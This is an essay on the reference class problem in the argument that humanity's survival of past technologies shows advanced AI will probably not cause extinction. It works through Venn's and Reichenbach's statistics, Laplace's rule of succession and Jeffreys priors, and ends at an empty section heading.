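# The reference class problem in counting the technologies humanity has survived

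## The argument from survived technologies and the problem hidden in it

The argument from survived technologies is an inductive argument about how dangerous a new invention is likely to be. It starts from a fact of history: people have invented an enormous number of things, some of them very dangerous, and humanity is still here. It ends in a forecast about the next invention. In recent years people have mostly used it to answer the fear that advanced AI, meaning AI that equals or exceeds humans at most intellectual work and can act on its own, could cause human extinction. In steps, it goes like this:

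1. Humanity has invented a great many technologies.
2. None of them has destroyed humanity.
3. Advanced AI is a technology.
4. Therefore advanced AI will probably not destroy humanity.

Logicians call an inference of this form a statistical syllogism. A certain share of Fs are G and this thing is an F, so the chance that it is G equals that share. Even if the premises are true, the thing may not be G, because the argument gives only a probability.

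A reference class is the set of past cases people use to judge how likely an outcome is in a new case. In this argument, it is the set of past technologies. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class, which is zero for the destruction of humanity. The survival record is the list of past technologies that did not destroy humanity, used as evidence about the next one.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps, and the third looks like a matter of vocabulary. People disagree about how much these steps support the fourth. Zero disasters in ten thousand cases justifies more confidence than zero in ten, even though the base rate is the same, so the strength of that support depends heavily on how long the list is.

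### How people make the argument

*Will AI Destroy the World?*, by the economist Jeffrey Miron, is one of the plainest recent statements of the argument. Miron first cites warnings about AI, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that it leads to human extinction within thirty years, and replies that we have heard this before. In 1946 a committee of atomic scientists under Einstein warned that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization," but they have not. After several more examples, Miron concludes that the pattern is consistent and that, although this time might be different, he would bet against it.

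Of Miron's six examples, however, only the nuclear warning was about the end of civilization. Another was a 1960s panic about automation and unemployment. The other four were forecasts that nobody would want a computer at home, that online commerce would never work, that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine, and that the iPhone would never win a significant share of its market. All four forecasters underestimated a technology, so someone who learned only from their mistakes would expect AI to have larger effects than the sceptics suppose.

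The political scientist John Mueller (2026) keeps closer to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He recalls that after the First World War, with its chemical weapons, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilization, and that in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau thought a strategic nuclear war was coming and that nothing could prevent it. However, Mueller counts predictions rather than technologies, so nuclear weapons appear in his list every time somebody eminent despaired over them, instead of once. Queen (2026) expresses the same thought by completing the headline *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* with the words "just like everything else was supposed to."

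Mueller also complains that the current alarm is harder to refute than Morgenthau's. If people say that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade and humanity is still here in ten years, they can claim they were 90% right. This is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but someone who makes that forecast gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the decade, so it shouldn't be counted among prophecies of inevitable doom without further argument.

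Other versions of the argument use a wider reference class. QOSHE's *How A Techno-Optimist Became A Grave Skeptic* (2026), an opinion piece, recalls fears that railways would cause mental breakdowns, that bicycles would make women infertile or insane, and that electricity would bring moral decay. None of these feared harms was extinction. The fears faded and living standards rose, so the writer expected AI to go the same way, but became less confident during the Covid years. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), a think-tank commentary, uses the same wide class to argue that society should manage AI as it has managed every important technology, through evolving rules and practices.

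The most careful version of the argument, in Krishnan's *The AI vibe shift*, claims less. It starts with a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether we can survive technology and judged the globe "dangerously small" for the explosive power people would command by 1980. Seventy years on, the world's population is about three times larger and real income per head has doubled. Krishnan infers that advanced technology "doesn't inevitably translate into catastrophe," but adds that none of this proves the future safe. This claim is much easier to defend than step 4, because surviving one dangerous technology is enough to refute "inevitably", while "probably not" requires a count.

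Critics of the argument tend to concede that it has some force. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay written to help people who worry about AI answer common objections, treats it as a legitimate but weak induction, a rule of thumb for someone who has not yet looked at the evidence. One of its counterexamples is the number of horses and mules in the United States, which once looked like a dependable trend but has since fallen back below 10 million.

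### The urn of invention

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are inventions that do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it." Once drawn, a ball cannot be put back. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that humanity has been especially careful.

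Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states possess nuclear weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known that a bomb would be so hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, a great many people could each have destroyed a city, and some of them would have done it. Bostrom sees little chance that civilization as we know it would have lasted. He writes that humanity instead drew a gray ball.

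Bostrom's urn metaphor can illustrate the reassuring argument as well as his own. Someone who has drawn a thousand balls from a well-shaken urn, none of them black, has good reason to think black balls are rare. Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains any black balls, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

But inventions, unlike balls in an urn, don't come as separate items with their colours fixed in advance, as Bostrom's own material shows. His broad sense of "technology" includes scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes, so a list of technologies has no obvious end. It is also hard to say where one ball stops and the next begins. Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a single gray ball, yet he describes several separate occasions for disaster in their history. Before the first test in 1945, physicists had to calculate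 whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo test, an early hydrogen bomb, predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in that calculation and not the earlier one. His account leaves open whether the hydrogen bomb was a second draw or a second look at the first ball.

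A ball's colour is also hard to determine, because it can depend on which other balls people have drawn. Missile submarines steadied the Cold War because neither side could hope to find and sink the other's fleet in a first strike. Bostrom argues that if somebody had invented an easy way to track the submarines, the same warheads would have been far more likely to lead to war. He grants in a note that the metaphor has important limitations.

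Writers who agree on the record disagree about what produced it. Bostrom attributes it to luck, while Krishnan argues that people make technology safe as they build it because otherwise nobody would use it. The journalist and priest George Pitcher, who thinks the present alarm about AI is overdone, cites the Millennium Bug in *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026). This was a fault in computer dates that was expected to crash aircraft at midnight on 31 December 1999. Pitcher worked on the problem in the British Cabinet Office and says nothing happened "because we were on top of it." If luck explains the record, each new technology is another gamble, but if effort explains it, the record is good evidence about the next technology only to the extent that people will make a similar effort and it will work again.

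### John Smith's many classes

The reference class problem is much older than the debate about AI. The English logician John Venn described it in a book on chance first published in 1866. Suppose that eight out of ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, and that John Smith is fifty. Based on his age alone, he has an eight in ten chance of reaching sixty-one. But he also has tuberculosis and comes from a northern country, and each of these facts puts him in another class with its own death rate. Nothing about Smith determines which class is the right one to use.

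Venn made up some figures to show how far apart the answers can be. This time John Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Suppose 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three figures can be accurate, so Smith's chance of surviving the year is 98%, 90% or 20%, depending on which group is used.

The problem is fairly mild when one class lies inside another. A narrower class resembles John Smith more closely but contains fewer people, eventually too few for a stable rate, so one has to balance resemblance against numbers. The problem is worse when the classes only partly overlap. Venn imagines that nine out of ten English people are worse off for living in Madeira, while nine out of ten consumptives are better off. The two figures conflict for a consumptive English person deciding whether to go. It is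 common sense to give the illness more weight than the nationality, but Venn points out that this judgement draws on medical knowledge that neither figure contains. The proper remedy would be to collect figures on consumptive English people.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose *Theory of Probability* appeared in English in 1949, stated the point in general form and made its present name familiar. To find the probability of a single event, one must first place it in a reference class. The reference class problem is that an event belongs to many classes, which give different probabilities, and there is no agreed way to pick the right one. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Treating probability as a degree of belief does not remove the problem, because a person who wants to base a belief on past cases still has to decide which cases to use.

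Like Venn's consumptive Englishman, advanced AI belongs to two classes with different histories. It is a technology, but it would also be the arrival of something more capable than the people already here, and that class has a grimmer history. Bostrom mentions that the inventions that carried Europeans across the oceans could count as a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia, and that the technological superiority of *Homo sapiens* probably helped to drive the Neanderthals extinct. Venn's remedy isn't available here because nobody has records of earlier advanced AIs and what became of their inventors.

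The technological case differs from Venn's in two further ways. First, Venn's tables give different rates, whereas every class made up only of past technologies gives a human extinction rate of zero, because humanity is not extinct. The choice among such classes matters because it changes the number of cases and their similarity to AI. The rate itself changes only if someone includes things other than technologies or counts disasters less severe than extinction. Second, Venn observed that an insurance office could charge John Smith by either table and come out right in the long run, provided its customers kept arriving in the same proportions. An insurer's errors cancel over thousands of customers, but errors about extinction cannot cancel this way because extinction can happen only once.

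Venn added a warning about that proviso. Once consumptives learned that they would pay less by declaring their illness, they would do so, and the tables would stop being true. Forecasts of doom can also become false because people act on them. *Memetic Judo #1* cites the hole in the ozone layer as a real danger that governments averted because of early warnings. That warning would look the same as a false alarm in a list of failed prophecies.

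### Four choices behind any count

Anyone who turns the survival record into a number has made four choices, whether or not they noticed.

1. **Which inventions to admit.** The list can take in every idea and institution, as Bostrom's does, or only devices, or only threatening inventions, meaning those that an informed person at the time could reasonably have feared might cause extinction. Bicycles are on the first two lists and not on the third.
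2. **At what grain to divide them.** Grain is how finely one cuts the history of technology into separate items. "Nuclear technology" can be one item, or each bomb design can be an item of its own.
3. **What to count as survival.** Bostrom finds no civilization that its own inventions clearly destroyed, but he notes that the people of Easter Island may have helped to bring about their own collapse by felling their forests. For most of his paper he also sets the bar well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade. A lower bar lets in more failures.
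4. **Whether advanced AI belongs on the list.** Krishnan writes that AI is beginning to feel like ordinary IT. Pitcher compares it with nuclear energy, and then compares the alarm about it with conspiracy theories about vaccines. *Memetic Judo #1* files it with nuclear war and environmental collapse. Mueller finds it odd that anyone should fear what he calls an intellectual development at all.

The choices also interact. Someone who counts only threatening inventions gets a short list, but can make it long again by counting each warhead separately. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell that this happened.

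## How a count of safe technologies becomes a probability

Suppose somebody makes all four choices and arrives at a list of n technologies, none of which destroyed humanity. The observed rate of disaster is zero, but the risk may not be, because a list with no disasters is common even when the risk is large. If each invention had a 5% chance of destroying humanity, humanity would still survive ten in a row about 60% of the time.

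Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, and they meet it mostly in medicine. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a case from Smith's family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The programme had never produced a false positive. If that meant false positives were impossible, she certainly had the disorder. The researchers instead combined the record with medical experts' advice and put the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000. Because the disorder was far rarer than that, her chance of having it was only about 5%.

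Getting a usable number from a clean record requires adding something to it, usually a prior, meaning how likely each possible rate seemed before the data came in.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the classic answer in 1774. His rule of succession gives the chance of an outcome on the next trial from how often it occurred before. After n cases without a disaster, the chance that the next case brings one is 1/(n+2). The derivation takes five steps:

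1. Let p be the unknown chance of disaster in each case. Before looking at the record, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is the uniform prior.
2. If the rate is p, the chance that n cases all pass safely is (1 − p)^n.
3. Nobody knows p, so average (1 − p)^n over all its values. The average is 1/(n+1).
4. By the same reasoning, the chance that n+1 cases all pass safely is 1/(n+2).
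5. Divide the result of step 4 by the result of step 3. Given n safe cases, the next is safe with probability (n+1)/(n+2), which leaves 1/(n+2) for disaster.

Step 3 can also be understood without calculus. Under a uniform prior, every number of disasters among ten cases, from zero to ten, is equally likely beforehand. There are eleven such numbers, so the probability of no disasters is 1/11.

The rule also fits Bostrom's urn, where nobody can put a ball back. If every mixture of colours is equally likely at the start, the answer is still 1/(n+2), however many balls the urn holds. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces this result to the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, who published it in 1799.

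### The Jeffreys prior and the upper bound

Many statisticians prefer to express ignorance with the Jeffreys prior instead of the uniform prior. The Jeffreys prior, written Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a standard starting assumption about an unknown rate that puts extra weight on rates near 0 and 1. As Winkler and colleagues explain, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* disasters in *a*+*b* cases, so the estimate after *n* clean cases is *a*/(*a*+*b*+*n*). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), or one disaster in two imaginary cases, which gives 1/(*n*+2) again. The Jeffreys prior amounts to half a disaster in one case, which gives 0.5/(*n*+1), or 1/(2*n*+2).

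A third approach uses no prior and finds the highest rate at which a clean record would not be surprising. Setting the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.01 and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.01^(1/n), or about 4.6/n for long records. At any higher rate, a clean record would have had less than a 1% chance. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the general formula for small trials of new treatments and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients were unharmed. Doctors more often use a 5% threshold, for which the bound is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember that figure when they have not yet had a disastrous complication.

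| Clean cases (n) | Rule of succession, 1/(n+2) | Jeffreys prior, 1/(2n+2) | Upper bound, 1 − 0.01^(1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 36.9% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.46% |

The rule of succession and the Jeffreys formula estimate the chance of disaster in the next case. The upper bound of 36.9% only means that the record is strong evidence against any higher rate, so it should not be read as an estimate of the risk from an eleventh invention.

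### What ten clean cases can support

With ten cases, the choice of prior matters a great deal. Winkler and colleagues tried a family of supposedly neutral priors, from the uniform prior to ones that put nearly all their weight near 0 and 1. After ten cases with no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate ranged from 23.8% down to arbitrarily close to zero.

More data shrinks the gap between the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates from nearly four percentage points at n = 10 to a twentieth of a point at n = 1,000, but the Laplace estimate stays about twice as large. This is because, when there are no disasters to count, the numerator comes entirely from the prior.

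A clean record of ten technologies cannot support a claim that the risk is one in a million. If the true risk were one in ten, all ten would pass safely 35% of the time. If it were one in a million, all ten would almost always pass. The record is therefore less than three times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, which is weak evidence for choosing between rates that differ by a factor of 100,000. The rule of succession gives a risk of one in a million only after 999,998 clean cases. The Jeffreys formula requires about half as many, and the upper bound requires about 4.6 million.

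Someone can consistently put the risk at one in a million after ten safe technologies only if they put it close to that before the first. Suppose their prior is equivalent to one disaster in a million imaginary cases. Ten real cases without a disaster lower the estimate from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,010. They may have good reasons for such a prior, but those reasons must come from something other than the survival record.

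The uniform prior is not neutral either, since anyone who adopts it is 99% sure at the outset that the rate is above 1%. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on real knowledge instead, and give the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The uniform prior puts the next patient's risk at 0.59% and the Jeffreys prior puts it at 0.30%, both higher than the old agent's rate despite the new agent's clean record. A prior built around the old agent's rate gives 0.022%. For extinction by a new technology there is no old agent with a known rate, so a better prior has to come from argument.

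### More than one invention to come

The argument from survived technologies is usually about the next invention, but people will keep inventing things after that. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at least one disaster in the next m cases, after n safe ones, is m/(n+m+1). As in the derivation above, the chance that all n+m cases are safe is 1/(n+m+1). Dividing this by 1/(n+1), the chance that the first n are safe, gives the chance that the next m are safe too, (n+1)/(n+m+1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one disaster.

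After 100 safe cases, the risk is about 1% for the next case, 9% for the next ten together, and almost 50% for the next hundred. Treating each of the hundred as a separate 1-in-102 gamble would give 63%, which is too high because each further safe case would be a reason to lower the estimated risk for the next one.

A record can therefore be reassuring about one invention without being reassuring about the whole future. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes an example from the nineteenth-century English logician Augustus De Morgan, in which 100 instances have been examined and 1,000 remain. If the first 100 were all alike, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining ones being like them.

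### Exchangeable cases and a constant rate

These formulas hold only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order and identity carry no information about the next one. A rough test is to shuffle the list and hide the names. If that would change someone's forecast, the cases are not exchangeable for that person.

The derivation also assumed a single rate p for every case. This assumption is closely related to exchangeability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone who judges an endless series of cases exchangeable will forecast exactly as if each case had the same unknown chance of disaster.

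Technologies could easily fail the shuffling test. Suppose 90 of 100 past inventions were too weak to kill everyone, and the other ten could have. Only those ten provide much evidence about the risk from a powerful new invention, so the rule of succession puts the chance that it kills everyone at 1 in 12 instead of 1 in 102.

The risk per invention might also change over time. Suppose the first of ten inventions carried a risk of 0.01% and each later one was twice as dangerous as the one before. All ten would pass safely about 90% of the time. The eleventh would then carry a risk of 10%, the twelfth 20% and the thirteenth 41%, but as long as each passed safely, the rule of succession's estimate would fall from 8.3% to 7.7% to 7.1%. If Krishnan is right that people make technology safe as they build it, and they are getting better at it, the rule instead overstates the risk. The rule also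 assumes that a disaster would have appeared in the record, which observation selection effects put in doubt when the disaster is extinction.

Even when cases are exchangeable, a clean record can make the next case more likely to be harmful. If people knew that an urn held 100 balls, exactly one of them black, the chance of drawing the black ball next would be 1% at first, 2% after fifty white balls had been removed and 10% after ninety. John Venn objected to the rule of succession with examples like this, in which past success makes future success less likely. Zabell notes that de Finetti's general version of the rule covers these examples because it allows any starting belief about what is in the urn. Laplace's formula is the special case in which every mixture is considered equally likely at the start.

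### Objections to the rule

Laplace illustrated his rule with the sun. It had risen every day for 5,000 years, so he put the odds of it rising the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. People have ridiculed the calculation ever since because anyone who knows why the sun rises is much surer than that, though Laplace said so himself in the next sentence. De Morgan defended the rule by arguing that it applies only to "pure induction", where one knows nothing except how often the thing has happened, and that its probabilities are minimum values which other knowledge can raise.

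That defence works well for the sun, since everything else we know about it makes another sunrise more likely. It works less well for technology, because knowing how an invention works could make it look either safer or more dangerous than the record alone suggests. The risk could therefore be higher or lower than 1/(n+2).

A deeper objection is that, with no cases at all, the uniform prior makes the rule give a 50% chance of disaster, so the first tool anyone ever made would have had an even chance of causing extinction. The usual justification for this prior was the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we know of no reason to prefer one. John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone who cannot read Arabic should therefore give every statement in Arabic an even chance of being true. The Jeffreys prior also starts at 50%, and for this reason Freitas-Groff,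 in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, expects his own Jeffreys estimates from past inventions to be too high. Modern defenders mostly concede the point. Zabell considers possibilities equally probable only when somebody judges that they are, which makes the uniform prior one opinion among many.

Another complaint is that the rule never lets anyone become confident of a general law. By Laplace's figures, the chance that the sun rises every day for the next 4,000 years is only 56%. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed fixing this by putting half of one's initial belief on the hypothesis that exceptions never happen and spreading the other half evenly over the possible rates. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that the chance of disaster in the next case after n clean cases then falls to 1/(n+2)², which is 0.7% for ten cases and about one in a million for 1,000.

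Of the formulas here, this one treats a clean record most favourably, yet ten cases still leave the probability far above one in a million. It also requires a strong prior, which for technologies means starting out 50% sure that no possible invention could destroy humanity. Someone who starts out 10% sure gets about nine in a million after 1,000 cases.

Some philosophers would refuse to do the calculation at all. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that probability applies only to events that repeat in large numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* discusses his example of whether Germany would ever go to war with Liberia. On his view, such a war has no probability, and presumably neither does human extinction. Those who treat probability as a degree of belief reply that people can still be more or less confident that such an event will happen, and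 that following the rules of probability at least keeps their beliefs consistent with one another.

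## Which inventions are let into the count

Each of these formulas needs a count of past cases, so someone has to decide which inventions to include. The loosest rule counts every technology. A stricter one counts only major technologies, for which there is economists' category of general-purpose technologies. The strictest counts only threatening inventions, those that informed people at the time had reason to fear.

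| Rule | Cases (n) | Rule of succession | Jeffreys prior | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every technology | 500 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 109 million |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 17.5% |
| Threatening inventions | 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 36.9% |

The 500 million is one essayist's rough estimate, the 24 comes from a published list, and the ten is a round number chosen for illustration. The rule of succession's estimate is about forty million times higher in the bottom row than in the top one, even though the rows reflect no new information about any invention.

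### Every technology

The top row depends on how broadly one defines "technology." Bostrom includes any template or procedure that helps people achieve something, even an ideology or a meme. That breadth suits his purpose of finding out what could devastate civilization, since a dangerous idea need not be a device. It is much less useful for counting, because nobody knows how many memes there have been.

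The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* estimates that there have been more than 500 million inventions. It starts from at least 100 million patents and the 120 million papers in Microsoft's academic database, then adds a guess for everything that patents and papers miss. If the true figure is a billion, the average risk per invention has to be below about 1 in 1.4 billion for humanity to be more likely than not to survive them all.

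The essay doesn't treat this low figure as a forecast, since the invention that kills everyone "will certainly not be an average one." The number of inventions is also growing, and at the present rate of growth, people might make three billion a year by about 2200. At a risk of 1 in 1.4 billion each, humanity would have only a 12% chance of surviving such a year. The essay points out that this calculation is odd, because anyone alive in 2200 would have billions more safe inventions to learn from. The rule of succession allows for such learning, but it still gives a 75% chance of at least one disaster in the three billion inventions that follow a billion safe ones.

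Counting institutions and ideologies as inventions makes the list longer, but it also brings in harmful cases along with the harmless ones. According to the same essay, states carried out the human actions that came closest to Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15% of the world's population. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10%.

### Hair clips and weapons

Holly Elmore, who advocates a pause in AI development, argues in *The "technology" bucket error* (2023) that "technology" is not one kind of thing. Her examples include controlled fire, the plow, the personal computer and a butterfly hair clip. These all draw on knowledge of the natural world and tend to increase what people can do, but she sees no useful trend in whether technology as a whole is good or bad. A "bucket error" is the mistake of lumping separate ideas together. The standard example is a girl who believes that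 writers must spell correctly and so cannot bear to admit that she misspelled a word.

Adding inventions that were not powerful enough to destroy humanity, such as the hair clip and the plow, to a survival count doesn't change the estimate of q, the chance that an invention with that power actually does so. If k of the n past inventions were that powerful, the chance of a clean record is (1 − q)^k × 1^(n−k), because the other n − k inventions were bound to pass safely. The second factor is 1 whatever the value of q, so the estimate is the same however many such inventions are counted.

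Harmless inventions do help in estimating how risky the next invention is when nobody knows what it will be. If ten of 100 past inventions were powerful, the next one has about a 10% chance of being powerful, and a 1 in 12 chance of causing disaster if it is. The overall risk is about 0.8%, close to the 1 in 102 (about 1%) that the rule of succession gives for the whole list.

A defender of the widest class can reply that advanced AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows which narrower class it belongs to, and it's safer to use the one class everybody agrees it belongs to. This is a reasonable answer to someone who proposes self-replicating bioweapons as the reference class, because that choice nearly assumes the conclusion. But it does little to justify counting the hair clip, because even people who know little about advanced AI know it could do more than a hair clip can.

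Elmore would still use reference classes, but much finer ones, such as other machine-learning models when predicting what an AI system will be able to do. She adds that AI could just as accurately be called a "weapon" or an "alien mind".

She also complains that enthusiasts choose their examples selectively. When they list the inventions that proved the Luddites wrong, they often forget nuclear bombs and chemical weapons, which governments restricted because they expected these weapons to make the world worse. She asks whether those restrictions have held the world back. If they haven't, then technology isn't always good.

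This is a fair objection to the claim that technology is good, but it works differently against the claim that technology is survivable. The atomic bomb is evidence against the first claim, but it is probably the most valuable evidence for the second, because it has not killed everyone. Leaving weapons out therefore weakens the survival argument, and some people who make that argument, including Miron and Mueller, do count the bomb.

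### Barnett's default

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied to Elmore in the comments under her essay. He agreed with most of it, including that calling technology good or bad doesn't settle what AI will do. But he thought it rational to presume that technological progress is good unless sufficient evidence overrides that presumption. He compared this with the rule that lying is bad. Some lies are justified, but the rule is usually right, and it reminds him to ask for strong evidence before making an exception. He also suspected that most people are too pessimistic about new technology, and that this bias affects how they see AI.

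Elmore asked Barnett why he didn't already regard AI as an exception. He answered that AI could make people extremely wealthy and cure aging and disease, and that he had seen no good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe by default. Another commenter, Julian Hazell, then distinguished whether AI will probably be good from whether its risk is acceptable, two questions the discussion had been conflating. Someone could put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, expect the other 90% to be wonderful, and still find the risk unacceptable because the stakes are so high and the decision would be so hard to reverse.

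Barnett agreed. He said the existential risk from AI was "way too high" and he supported safety research and careful regulation. He was defending only the narrower claim that AI is not an exception to the rule that technology is good. In her last reply, Elmore said the answer depends on how bad the worst technologies could be and on whether the category includes things designed to cause harm. She had a very positive view of most technology but wasn't sure how she would judge the whole category with those included.

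By the end they disagreed about very little that bears on extinction. "Technology is generally good" describes the usual outcome, and it would still be true if nine technologies were wonderful and the tenth killed everyone. Barnett's default is therefore compatible with a large risk. His comparison with lying also has a weakness. Every lie misleads somebody, which is usually how it does harm, but a plow and a computer virus share no feature that would make them both good.

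### General-purpose technologies

Counting only major technologies excludes minor ones such as the hair clip. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in the 1990s for inventions, such as the steam engine, that spread through an economy and lead to many others. In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them. The list runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology and includes writing, bronze, the factory system and the internet.

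The same three economists later set out six criteria. According to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a general-purpose technology

1. develops together with a cluster of technologies that support it;
2. makes many further inventions possible;
3. helps to transform society, politics and the economy through some of those inventions;
4. has no close substitutes;
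5. has a wide range of applications;
6. starts out crude and becomes more complex.

Whether an invention counts as a general-purpose technology is a matter of degree. The electronic computer, for example, clearly didn't qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but people can argue about when that changed. Scholars also disagree about how many technologies to count, and some recognize only two or three since the Industrial Revolution. Under the rule of succession, a list of three survived technologies gives a 20% chance of disaster from the next one, compared with 3.8% for a list of 24.

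Other economists dispute the criteria and the list. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject the fourth criterion because nearly every such technology has some substitute. Even electricity had to compete with gas for household customers in the 1930s. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), in his review of *Economic Transformations*, asks why the wheel is on the list when the pulley, the lever and the ball bearing are not. He also doubts whether "factory production" is a technique.

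The list's vague boundaries matter less for a survival count than its criteria, which select technologies that are important to an economy. These are often not the ones that could end the world. The list leaves out nuclear weapons, which have very few uses, and includes lean production, a way of running factories with little waste. Its compilers were studying economic growth, however, so nobody can accuse them of choosing entries to make AI look safe or dangerous. That makes the list a useful check on those drawn up with AI in mind, although entries such as bronze are still a poor guide to extinction risk.

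### Threatening inventions and hindsight

Freitas-Groff uses the strictest rule. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could imagine a path to something like extinction. He calls the choice subjective. His estimates for a threatening invention run from about 0.6% to 6%, depending on how he counts.

Under this rule, the record measures how often an invention that looked as if it might kill everyone did so, rather than how often inventions in general kill everyone. That is much closer to what people want to know about advanced AI, which informed people already fear. But the rule leaves a short list, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

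The main difficulty with counting only inventions that would have seemed dangerous at the time is that whoever makes the list today knows how everything turned out. Someone who can't forget that the atomic bomb left the atmosphere intact will leave out dangers that were once open questions and make the list too short, while someone who takes every old panic seriously will make it too long. The idea that humanity might die out dates only from roughly the Enlightenment. Nobody could have feared extinction from bronze, so a strict reading of the rule excludes nearly everything invented before the eighteenth century.

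Foresight also fails for discoveries whose uses come later. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the example of quantum mechanics. If a nuclear war kills billions of people, quantum mechanics will turn out to have been a black ball, but nobody would have predicted that when physicists were working it out.

Freitas-Groff tries to avoid hindsight by starting with technologies whose outcomes nobody knows yet. He counts the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly claim could cause extinction, and uses that share to estimate how many past inventions would have looked equally dangerous to him at the time. If the share were 2%, he would estimate that ten out of 500 past inventions would have looked that dangerous.

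This method avoids being misled by known outcomes, but it assumes that frightening inventions were as common in the past as they are now. The review article *Extinction of the human species* notes that scientific and technical developments of the last century made powerful weapons such as nuclear bombs possible. If dangerous inventions used to be rarer, the method counts too many of them and underestimates the risk. What people wrote at the time is better evidence where it exists.

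### Five test cases

Dynamite is easy to exclude. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and it made destruction easier, but each charge affects only what is near it. An informed person could have feared more deaths in war without fearing the end of humanity.

The atomic bomb is just as easy to include, because physicists put their fear in writing. Robert Oppenheimer commissioned a report on the danger of igniting the air. The report, which Bostrom quotes, was reassuring, but it called its argument complex, said it lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation, and described further work as highly desirable. Even someone who was fully reassured on that point could have feared a nuclear war.

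Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, is harder to classify. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and the following year scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safeguards. They worried mainly that altered microbes would spread disease. Whether the technique belongs on the list depends on whether people must have feared extinction or only been unable to rule it out at the time.

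Whether particle colliders belong in the count depends on who is considered informed. Some people feared that collisions would create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without this happening. A person who knew that argument had little reason to be afraid. Someone who counts every technology whose dangers experts thought worth investigating would still include colliders.

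Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s despite public-health experts' warnings about lead poisoning. It harmed people around the world for decades, but nobody had reason to think it would kill everyone, so it is left out of the count.

Only the bomb clearly belongs on the list, since dynamite and leaded petrol are clearly excluded and the other two are debatable. Such disputes matter less than the choice of inclusion rule. If half the entries on a list of ten were doubtful, removing them would raise the rule of succession's estimate from 8.3% to 14.3%, a small change compared with the gap between ten cases and 500 million.

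The rule misses dangers that nobody foresees. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are potent greenhouse gases that manufacturers once valued as safe refrigerants. Governments phased them out after scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. Bostrom imagines a history in which industry needed far more of them and their effect on the climate was dramatic but delayed. Nobody could have predicted that disaster from a list of threatening inventions. This gap is serious when estimating the total risk from technology, but less so for AI, whose dangers people have been discussing for decades.

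### Bans and inventions nobody built

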